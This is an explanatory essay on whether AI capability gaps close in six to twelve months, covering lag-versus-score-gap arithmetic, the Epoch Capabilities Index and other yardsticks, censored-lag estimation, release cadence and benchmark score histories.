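# How Quickly Gaps Between AI Model Generations Close: Evidence for a Six-to-Twelve-Month Cycle and What to Infer from It

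## What the claim says and what would make it true

People who follow AI often say that the gap between the best large language models and those behind them closes every six to twelve months. They conclude, for example, that a firm should wait a year before it buys, or that a dangerous skill in today's best model will be available to everyone by next summer. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing share of office software. A few companies build the best-known ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, and they release new versions every few months. These versions differ in ability and price, and some run only on the developer's servers while others are free for anyone to download.

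The claim leaves out what is behind and what it catches up with. It could mean that newer models fix the weaknesses of older ones, that the same capability becomes cheaper, or that rival developers match the leader. Evidence for one of these is mostly not evidence for the others.

### Repair, price and catch-up

The repair claim concerns successive models from a single developer. For example, a user asks a chatbot to reconcile two messy spreadsheets and gets nonsense, then tries again with the next version and gets the right answer. If the claim holds, each new version can do most of what the previous one could not.

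Test scores give a rough check on the repair claim. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has collected many models' results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered 47% correctly in February 2024. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 79% correctly, which cut the share of wrong answers by about 60%. But Claude 4 Opus, released three months later, scored only 80%. Whether these scores support the repair claim therefore depends on which two releases one compares.

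A tester could refute the claim by freezing a list of tasks that a flagship model fails and giving it to the developer's next flagship. If a year passes and the newest model still fails more than half the list, the claim is false for those tasks. The list has to stay fixed because testers keep replacing easy questions with hard ones, and a list rebuilt that way will always look full, however many of the old failures have disappeared. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 because scores had come so near the maximum that they no longer separated one model from another. For a set of research-level physics problems that it added in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) started from 70 questions and threw out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt.

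The price claim is that cheaper, smaller models soon match the capability of the best earlier ones. In August 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer with a long-running blog, compared Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B with models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a common measure of its size). Qwen has 27 billion, and he called it "truly astonishing". By October Artificial Analysis had run it on a laptop to do agent work. Cheaper tiers of commercial models have caught up in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, scored 156.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from many tests. Luna is the lowest-scoring of the three GPT-5.6 models, yet it matches GPT-5.3 Codex, the best model available in February.

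A level of capability that stays expensive would count against the price claim. To test for this, one can fix a budget or a machine in advance, pick a level that the best models reached a year ago, and look for a model within that limit that reaches it. If no model does, the claim fails at that level. Without the advance commitment, the claim is close to unfalsifiable, because some model has always become cheaper at something.

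The catch-up claim is about how quickly other developers' models match the leading ones. For example, a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company needs a model on its own servers. In July 2026 it could download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Epoch AI scores at 157.3, slightly above what OpenAI was selling in February. The claim fails if rivals or downloadable models take more than a year to reach such levels, or never reach them. If it is meant to cover every case, it has already failed, because Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023 but by 14 months at one point, so the version worth testing is about the typical case.

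Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A laboratory could fix nearly all of its current model's weaknesses in the next one and so increase its lead over its rivals. It could also make a smaller version of its best model that sells for a tenth of the price, while nobody else manages to copy the original.

### Lag and score gap

The *frontier* is the highest capability score of any model publicly available on a given date. Any better models that developers have not released do not count. A *follower* is a model that is catching up with an earlier frontier level. It may be a cheaper tier, a small model, a rival laboratory's model, or an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run.

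A *generation* is one step in a developer's series of flagship releases, but the term is imprecise. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, with several strong models in between. It disappointed some people at release. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes their disappointment to the more frequent releases, noting that GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4 but only a little ahead of the models just before it.

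In a hypothetical chart of capability scores by month, two straight lines each rise one point a month. The upper line is the frontier, which is at 108 in January, and the lower line is a follower, which is at 100.

The *score gap* is the vertical distance between the frontier and the follower, which is 8 points in January. The *lag* is the horizontal distance, or the time between the frontier reaching a level and the follower reaching the same level. The follower reached 100 in January and the frontier reached it the previous May, so the lag is eight months.

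The two lines on this chart are parallel, so the gap between the frontier and the follower never closes, even though the follower reaches each level eight months after the frontier did. The claim that the gap closes in eight months is true of any particular level, but false of the gap between the two models on sale today.

Next, let both lines climb two points a month. The follower is still 8 points down. But the frontier now needs only four months to gain 8 points, so once the faster climb has lasted that long, the lag is four months. In general, if the frontier follows the line F(t) = a + st and the follower sits G points beneath it, the lag L is whatever makes F(t − L) equal to F(t) − G. That gives

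L = G / s,

the score gap divided by the slope of the frontier.

So "the gap is shrinking" can be true in months and false in points. The score gap could even widen from 8 points to 10 while the lag fell from eight months to five. (It works the other way as well. If the frontier slowed to half a point a month, a follower that had cut its deficit from 8 points to 6 would end up a full year behind.)

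Something like the first case has happened. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. An 8-point gap amounts to 16 months at the older pace and about seven at the newer one. A follower that stayed 8 points behind would therefore have cut its lag in months by more than half. It would have had to speed up along with the leader to do so, but it would not have narrowed the gap in points.

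The simple division can mislead because real models' scores do not rise in a straight line. For the best open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI reports an average score gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months, whereas the formula would give nearly seven. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the frontier advances in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that laboratories release models weeks or months apart and that a follower rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly. The analyst has to compare the follower with the step above, the step below or a smoothed line through the steps, and the choice changes the estimated lag.

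### Four yardsticks

Both distances depend on what the vertical axis measures. Most of the evidence uses one of four scales.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed to compare models even though few have taken all the same tests and tests become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows item response theory, a statistical method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known results together and refits them as new results come in, so a model's ECI score can shift slightly after its release.

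The zero point of the ECI is arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the data of 1 September 2026, at 162.5, but Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is over six points wide, while the open-weight gap that people want to measure is about eight points.

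The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. The November 2026 version combines nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis describes the index as mainly text-based and in English, and warns that it may not apply directly to every use. The tests change between versions, so scores from different versions are not comparable. When the company moved from version 4.3 to version 5 in October 2026, it reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12. The change of tests could have produced that increase by itself, even if open-weight models had not fallen further behind. At the same time, the company launched a separate Progress Index, which also uses item response theory, to put models released years apart on the same scale.

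LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, measures which models' answers people prefer. Visitors to its website type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into an Elo rating for each model, as in chess. A 100-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time. In figures that Epoch AI gathered in 2025, GPT-5 had a rating of 1,461 and OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B had 1,330, so voters should prefer GPT-5 in roughly 68% of pairings. Many of the questions are too easy to distinguish a strong model from a middling one.

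Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that the best closed model led the best open-weight model on Arena by 8.04% in January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025. These figures show that the gap in scores narrowed, but converting them to a lag in months requires a separate estimate of how quickly scores rise.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, expresses a model's capability as a task length, called its *time horizon*. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was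 about 2 hours 17 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours measure how hard a task is for a person who is new to the project, not how long a model can work unattended, as people often assume. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third, so its two-hour figure does not mean it has an even chance on every task of that length. By May, METR was also warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, even though in January it had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

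### Where "six to twelve months" comes from

The claim has no single known source, and most versions of it are about open-weight models. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the lag is "about three to six months", citing Epoch's work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) went furthest, extending a straight line through the shrinking lags until it reached zero on the date in the title. Any falling straight line eventually reaches zero, so the date alone is weak evidence that the gap will close. Five weeks before that date, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind on Artificial Analysis's new index, and the model's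 developer had not yet released the weights.

The closest measured match is Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that anyone with one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. This is a specific form of the price claim. Epoch did not examine whether a new flagship fixes the previous one's failures, or how soon a rival laboratory with a full-sized model catches up. It also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

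In its review of the year, Epoch AI later concluded from the consumer-card result that any capability at the frontier is "likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". That may be right, but the evidence came from two question-and-answer tests, a composite index that included both of them, and a popularity vote, which together leave many capabilities unmeasured.

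## How a difference in scores is turned into months

For the best open-weight models of early 2026, dividing the score gap by the frontier's slope gives a lag of nearly seven months, while Epoch AI reports four months. The figures differ because there are several ways to turn scores and release dates into a lag, and each measures something slightly different.

Six invented models are enough to show this. Suppose the frontier moves every six months, and a follower releases a model five months after each step:

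| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier A | 1 January, year 1 | 100 |
| Follower P | 1 June, year 1 | 98 |
| Frontier B | 1 July, year 1 | 112 |
| Follower Q | 1 December, year 1 | 110 |
| Frontier C | 1 January, year 2 | 124 |
| Follower R | 1 June, year 2 | 122 |

Each follower scores two points lower than the frontier model from five months earlier. Followers neither catch up nor fall further behind, and the scores contain no noise, so any disagreement about the lag comes from the method used to estimate it.

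### Four lags from six models

In the trend-line method, the analyst fits a line to the dates and scores of the models that led each group, then divides the vertical distance between the two lines by the slope of the frontier's line to get the lag. In the invented data, both lines rise two points a month and the follower's line is 12 points lower, so the lag is six months.

Real trend lines are rarely parallel. If the frontier follows F(t) = a + st and the follower f(t) = b + rt, the lag at date t is

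L(t) = (a − b + (s − r)t) / s,

which grows when the frontier climbs faster and shrinks when the follower does. The analyst then has to choose a date or take an average, as Epoch AI did for its estimate of models that run on a gaming card.

Another method starts from a single release, using the follower's score and release date D. The analyst uses a dated list of frontier models to find T, the date on which one first scored as high or higher. The lag is D − T. Follower R scored 122 on 1 June and Frontier C had passed that level on 1 January, so the lag is five months.

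This estimate is easy to check because it is based on a specific model that the follower has matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies it to the Artificial Analysis index. There, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is paired with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for a lag of 3.4 months. Across the 23 models that set a new open-weight record, the lag ranges from 2.2 to 9.8 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall capability, and with Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, in cyber capability.

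Looking back this way tends to underestimate the lag, because the matching model is usually somewhat better than the follower. Frontier C scored 124, and the frontier's trend line had passed 122 a month before C came out.

To calculate the daily average, the analyst chooses a period and, for each day in it, measures the time since the frontier passed the score of the best follower available. On 1 January of year 2, the best follower is Q, at 110. Frontier B passed that score on 1 July of year 1, so the lag is six months. No follower comes out in the next five months, so the lag grows to 11 months by the end of May. It drops to five months when R comes out, then starts to grow again. The average from January to June is eight months.

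The daily average lag is three months longer than the lag on release day, a difference equal to half the interval between the follower's releases. A follower that released more often could lower its daily average even if every new model was still five months behind at release. A buyer who needs a model on an arbitrary date faces a lag closer to the daily average than to the release-day figure.

The threshold method records when a frontier model first crossed each of several fixed scores and when a follower first did. The lag is the time between the two dates. With thresholds at 100, 110 and 120, Frontier A crosses 100 on 1 January of year 1. Follower P misses it by two points, so no follower crosses it until Q does, 11 months after A. The lags at 110 and 120 are five months each, which makes the average seven months. With thresholds at 95, 105 and 115, P would have crossed the lowest one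 and every lag would be five months. Using many closely spaced thresholds on many tests makes the result depend less on where each threshold happens to fall.

SemiAnalysis uses only one threshold for each era of models, the composite score of the first closed model of that era. It found a lag of 8.5 months for OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5. Starting the latest era with GPT-5.2 instead, which scored higher on the same tests, gives a lag of six months. SemiAnalysis changed the tests between eras, which may explain some of the decrease in the lag.

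### What counts as a match

In the invented data, a strict reader would say that follower R has not matched Frontier C, while a lenient one would call the two-point difference a tie. This choice has a large effect on the ECI, where the uncertainty around a single score can span six points or more.

Epoch AI chose the lenient rule for its four-month figure, which is a daily average from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. A model can therefore count as a match even if it is probably still worse. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. This explains most of the difference between the four-month figure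 and the seven months given by the simple division.

An Epoch AI study from October 2025 made a similar allowance. It counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126.

The gap between the invented models is even more sensitive to the rule. If a score within two points counts as a match, the daily average gap from January to June falls from eight months to about two. Q then counts as level with the frontier until C appears in January, and R counts as level with C from the day R comes out.

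Under the lenient rule, poor data shorten the measured lag. The less certain a follower's score is, the harder it is to show that the follower is worse, and the sooner it counts as having caught up. The strict rule avoids this problem but treats a half-point difference as real.

### The case for trend lines

In the essay on Chinese and American models, scaling01 argues for using trend lines to measure lag. Matching a follower with the frontier model scoring just above it makes the lag too short, and matching it with the one just below makes the lag too long. For follower R, the two methods give lags of five and 11 months. A fitted line avoids both errors and also shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking, which a single pair of models cannot show.

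The essay reports both kinds of estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. From early results, scaling01 calculated an ECI score of about 155.5. That put the model just above GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. The lag was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months by this method. The trend lines gave 6.1 months.

The trend-line figure falls outside the range given by neighbouring models because a fitted line need not pass through the newest model, and Kimi K3 probably scored above the trend for Chinese models. The same thing happened on the Artificial Analysis index, where neighbouring models gave 1.2 to 1.6 months and the trend lines gave 2.9.

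The main weakness of trend lines, as scaling01 admits, is that they hide a change of pace until several more models have confirmed it. The result also depends on the type of curve the analyst fits. But scaling01 counts only one or two changes of trend in about five years. The first came with reasoning models in 2024, and the second, which is more debatable, came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Neither had to do with a model's size, so scaling01 sees little reason to think that Kimi K3 broke the trend just by being very large. That seems a fair default, although a forecaster who relies on it will be late to notice if Kimi K3 does mark a change.

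### A threshold study with 17 benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026), a study on the forum LessWrong, applied the threshold method to 17 benchmarks and obtained about 110 lags. Most of the data came from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. On most tests, Ihle set a threshold at every five percentage points and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed it to when an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds at once. DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, and each of those thresholds counts as a lag of about 4.3 months.

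No benchmark has been run on every model, so the first model on record to cross a threshold may not have been the first that could. Ihle rejected a threshold if testing a missing model would probably have changed the lag by much. If the same two models set the lag at several thresholds of one benchmark, Ihle counted the pair once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions about what to reject. Ihle overruled some of them, each time to restore a lag the model had rejected.

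As of late May 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with public ones. On both sets, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Because the two sets have no benchmarks in common, Ihle takes their agreement as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real. Restricting the study to Chinese open-weight models made little difference for the period since July 2024. The lag was larger on the three reasoning benchmarks than on other kinds, but all three had private questions, so it is impossible to tell whether the reasoning or the privacy was responsible.

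The scores are of mixed quality. By Ihle's own audit, a single independent tester had run all the models in a comparable way on only six of the 17 benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of expert questions, every first crossing by an open-weight model relied on a score from public or self-reported sources. Other problems would exaggerate the lag. OpenAI paid for the mathematics test FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could raise its scores and make closed models appear to cross thresholds too early. Testers often use outside hosting companies to keep private questions from developers, and these companies sometimes run open-weight models badly. The first model across a threshold is often one that scored above its true level, and testers usually run more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to cross early by luck.

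In the comments, a reader asked how Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could be ten months behind at one point on the chart, when the models that beat it on ARC-AGI-2, a visual puzzle test, had all been released in July 2025 or later. Ihle replied that the model itself was less than ten months behind. It had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months, and the method assigns every gap to the release date of the open-weight model that closes it. In the invented data, for example, follower Q matches the frontier of five months earlier, but it is also the first follower to reach 100, after 11 months. The study therefore measures how long the gaps closed by new open-weight models had lasted, which can be considerably longer than those models' own lag.

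The same reader pointed out that recent data were sparse. METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had no official ARC-AGI-2 score. CAISI had run it and got 46%, but Ihle was reluctant to mix results from different set-ups. CAISI's score for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same test, for example, was 63%, against about 69% officially. The reader worked out that an official score near 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro would add lags of about five months and of eight to nine months. Ihle agreed, and conceded that scores like this could change the results.

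### Levels that no follower has reached

The threshold method cannot yet measure a lag for a level that the frontier has reached but no follower has. Statisticians call such a case *right-censored* because the analyst knows how long the wait has lasted so far but not how long it will last in total. Leaving these cases out makes the average lag too short, because a level that the frontier reached in the past year has a known lag only if a follower matched it in under a year.

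OpenAI's o1 models are a real example. Ihle records a lag of 4.3 months from o1-preview to R1 on several tests. On SemiAnalysis's own set of tests, the gap took 8.5 months to close and required a later version of R1. But on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, no open-weight model had caught up after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. An average of completed lags would leave out the WeirdML result, the longest wait of the three.

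Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some of the patients are still alive. The standard solution is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which uses unfinished cases for as long as someone was observing them. In the following invented example, today is 1 January of year 3:

| Level | Frontier reached it | Follower reached it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 January, year 1 | 1 July, year 1 | 6 |
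| 110 | 1 June, year 1 | 1 October, year 1 | 4 |
| 120 | 1 November, year 1 | 1 July, year 2 | 8 |
| 130 | 1 April, year 2 | not yet | 9 so far |
| 140 | 1 August, year 2 | not yet | 5 so far |

The three completed lags average six months. Including the two open lags at their current length raises the average to 6.4 months, which is still too low because both will keep growing.

To get the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the analyst sorts the rows by number of months and calculates what share of levels is still unmatched after each wait. All five levels went unmatched for at least four months. At four months a follower matched one of them, which leaves 4/5. The level of 140 has been open for only five months, so it tells the analyst nothing about later months and drops out of the count. Three levels remain at six months, and a follower matched one, so the share falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. At eight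 months a follower matched one of the remaining two, and the share falls to 27%. In general,

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all times tᵢ up to t,

where nᵢ is the number of levels still open and under observation just before tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number matched at that time. The share first drops below half at eight months, so the median lag is eight months, compared with six for the completed cases alone.

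The estimate assumes that the score levels are independent of one another and that recent levels will take about as long to match as older ones did. Neither assumption holds very well. A follower cannot reach 140 before it reaches 130, and one strong release may cross both on the same day. Five levels therefore contain less information than five independent observations, and an error range that treated them as independent would be too narrow. But the method does count long waits that have not yet ended, which an average of completed lags leaves out.

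### Looking back and looking forward

Ihle instead avoids the need for open thresholds by measuring the *backward lag*, which is how long ago the frontier reached the level that followers have reached today. The *forward lag* is how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 could describe either the forward lag of September 2024 or the backward lag of January 2025. Ihle assigns it to January 2025 and can therefore calculate the latest figure in the same way as the earlier ones, without guessing when today's open gaps will close.

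This makes the comparison over time fairer, but it can miss a growing lag. If open-weight developers stopped releasing better models, no more gaps would close, so no new points would appear on the chart. The curve would stay at its last value while the true lag grew by a month every month.

If both trend lines are straight, the backward lag is the score gap divided by the frontier's slope, and the forward lag is the same gap divided by the follower's slope. The two lags are equal only if the slopes are equal. For example, if a follower is 12 points behind and gains one point a month while the frontier gains two, its backward lag is six months and its forward lag is 12 months.

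The forward lag estimates when a free equivalent of today's best model will arrive, so it is always partly a forecast. scaling01 calculated it for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, using an estimated ECI score of 161. The trend for Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. The backward lag on the same trend lines was 6.1 months. scaling01 also fitted separate lines to Moonshot and Z.ai, the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, and each gave a forward lag of between eight and nine months.

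## How much each new generation improves on the last

A follower's lag depends partly on how fast the frontier moves, which depends on how often developers release better models and how much each one improves on the last. These two factors also determine whether the repair claim is true, which is that a developer's next flagship can do most of what its last one could not.

### Shorter waits between flagships

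OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, GPT-4 in March 2023, about 33 months later, and GPT-5 in August 2025, about 29 months after that. GPT-6 Astra followed 13 months later, in September 2026. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

Epoch AI's table of release dates lists six numbered updates between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol. With those included, OpenAI replaced its main model every 58 days on average from August 2025 to November 2026. Anthropic released six successors to Claude Opus 4 between May 2025 and July 2026, or one every 71 days on average. Its most powerful public line, Fable, began with version 5 on 9 June 2026. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

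Google's releases have been less regular. Gemini 3 came out seven months after Gemini 2.5, as Storyboard18's *Google unveils Gemini 3 with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2025) noted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed three months later. Google then released a series of cheaper Flash models, and more than seven months passed before Gemini 4 Argon. Google replaced Argon after about seven weeks. Its successor, Neon, was the fourth Gemini 4 model Google had released by mid-November, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. The flagship is Carbon, which Google unveiled in late October, as Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) explains.

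Counts for the whole industry make the pace look much faster. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 releases from seven laboratories since March 2023. The average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. No single laboratory releases models that often. If five laboratories each release a model every 40 days, at evenly spaced dates, a new model appears every eight days, but a customer who stays with one developer still waits 40. A sixth laboratory on the same schedule would cut the industry's average to under seven days, even if the others released no faster.

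Segreto found that the average gap between releases in 2026 was 29 days at Anthropic and 35 at OpenAI, about four times the figure for the industry as a whole. He appears to have counted second-tier models as well as flagships, which would explain why his gaps are shorter than the 58 and 71 days above. His list is also incomplete. It includes nothing from Meta after April 2025, but Epoch's table has Meta's Muse Spark a year later.

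New entrants do not explain all of the acceleration. Anthropic's average gap between releases was 116 days in 2024 and has since fallen to a quarter of that, while OpenAI's was 103 days and has fallen to about a third. Segreto attributes part of this to a one-time change, in which laboratories stopped saving up improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing them in small instalments. If he is right, a buyer in 2026 gets each improvement sooner, but more frequent releases do not by themselves mean that capability is rising faster.

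### Time at the top

Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed in first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 stayed there for about a year, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, and OpenAI's o1 had the next longest stay, at just over three months. The lead changed 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median stay was about seven weeks.

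Most of these changes were very small. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the median of the 17 changes is two points, and only o1-mini and o1, both from late 2024, raised the record by six points or more. Claude 3 Opus is ahead of GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while the 90% intervals around the two scores are about seven and nine points wide. With slightly different test results, several of the models that led for a few weeks might never have led.

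In eight of the 17 cases, one OpenAI model overtook another. Leads are much longer when counted by laboratory. On Epoch's central estimates, an OpenAI model was first for all but 39 days between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 of those days and Gemini 3 Pro for the other 23. The seven-week median is therefore a poor guide to how soon a leading laboratory loses its position.

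By November 2026 models from three laboratories had similar scores on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Mynavi News reported 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable led only at its highest reasoning setting. One setting lower, it tied with Astra at 62, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. He also reported that Epoch rated the two models equal on the ECI.

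### What six or twelve months adds

The frontier has recently risen by 14 ECI points a year, or 7 points every six months. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are six months and 7.4 points apart, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro are twelve months and 14.7 points apart.

Those models all held the record when they came out. For single developers the picture is more varied:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Months apart | Gain in ECI points |
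|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, 147.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 12 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 143.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, 157.7 | 12 | 15 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, 140.6 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 12 | 17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 | 11 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4, 146.9 | Grok 4.5, 153.9 | 12 | 7 |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, needed a year for the improvement that the frontier makes in six months. A customer who expects every developer to improve at the frontier's rate will sometimes be disappointed, even when the frontier itself is exactly on trend.

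Consecutive releases now differ by much less than the old generations did. At 14 points a year and one release every 58 days, each new OpenAI model should score about 2.2 points higher than the one before, which is well inside the uncertainty of either score. A 7-point gain takes about three releases. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, a gain that would take 20 months at the present rate.

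The frontier also does not move every month. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend line. No model released in the next nine weeks beat it, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within a point and a half. By mid-August the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above that record. Epoch projected that the line would reach about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174, which is as wide as eight months of progress.

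The estimated speedup in AI progress depends on how the analyst divides the models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. When reasoning models are compared with non-reasoning ones, the best score rises more than twice as fast among the reasoning models. But that comparison has only 13 record-holders in one group and 10 in the other, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

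### The share of the shortfall removed

The repair claim is about failures, and an index score does not show how many a new model has fixed. A benchmark scored from 0 to 100 gives a better idea. The *share of the shortfall removed* is

(new score − old score) / (100 − old score).

If the old model solved 60 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 80, the shortfall has fallen from 40 tasks to 20, a reduction of 50%.

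This is a net figure. The new model may have solved 25 of the 40 tasks that the old model failed (63%) and failed 5 that the old model got right. Checking this requires the results for each task, but developers usually publish only totals.

The measure also varies with the starting score, even when capability rises steadily. In Epoch's model, scores follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose that in every period capability rises just enough to multiply the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 7.4:

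| Period | Score | Share of the remaining shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | |
| 1 | 13% | 11% |
| 2 | 53% | 46% |
| 3 | 89% | 77% |
| 4 | 98% | 85% |

Capability improves by the same amount each time, but a person who looked at the test in period 1 would think models were making little progress on it, and one who looked in period 3 would think there had been a breakthrough. Real tests often deviate from the curve near the top, because some of their answer keys are wrong or a few tasks are much harder than the rest. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and the formula counts the missing five points as failures even though no later model can gain them.

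### Four benchmark histories

The best published scores on four difficult tests have changed as follows:

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Time between them | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | 84.6% | 9 months | 84% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% | 62.7% | under 6 months | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% | 61.4% | about 20 months | 55% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 97.6% | 14 months | 97%, on different problem sets |

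ARC-AGI-2, the visual puzzle test, is the clearest evidence for the repair claim. GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored 54.2% in December 2025, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work*. After the period in the table, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, which closed almost three quarters of the gap between 84.6% and 100%.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the goal by exploring. People can solve all of the environments. A model's score depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes it the state of the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, publishes scores with a standard harness and with an adapter that uses the developer's own memory features. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

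The Next Web (2026) quotes OpenAI's comparison of that 99.9% with 7.8% for Astra's predecessor. The 7.8% probably came from the standard harness, and if so, part of the improvement came from the software around the model. The standard harness is the fairer measure of progress between models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it in November, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes, so the newer model closed only a fifth of the remaining gap to 100% in about eleven weeks. With the adapter, it scored 100%.

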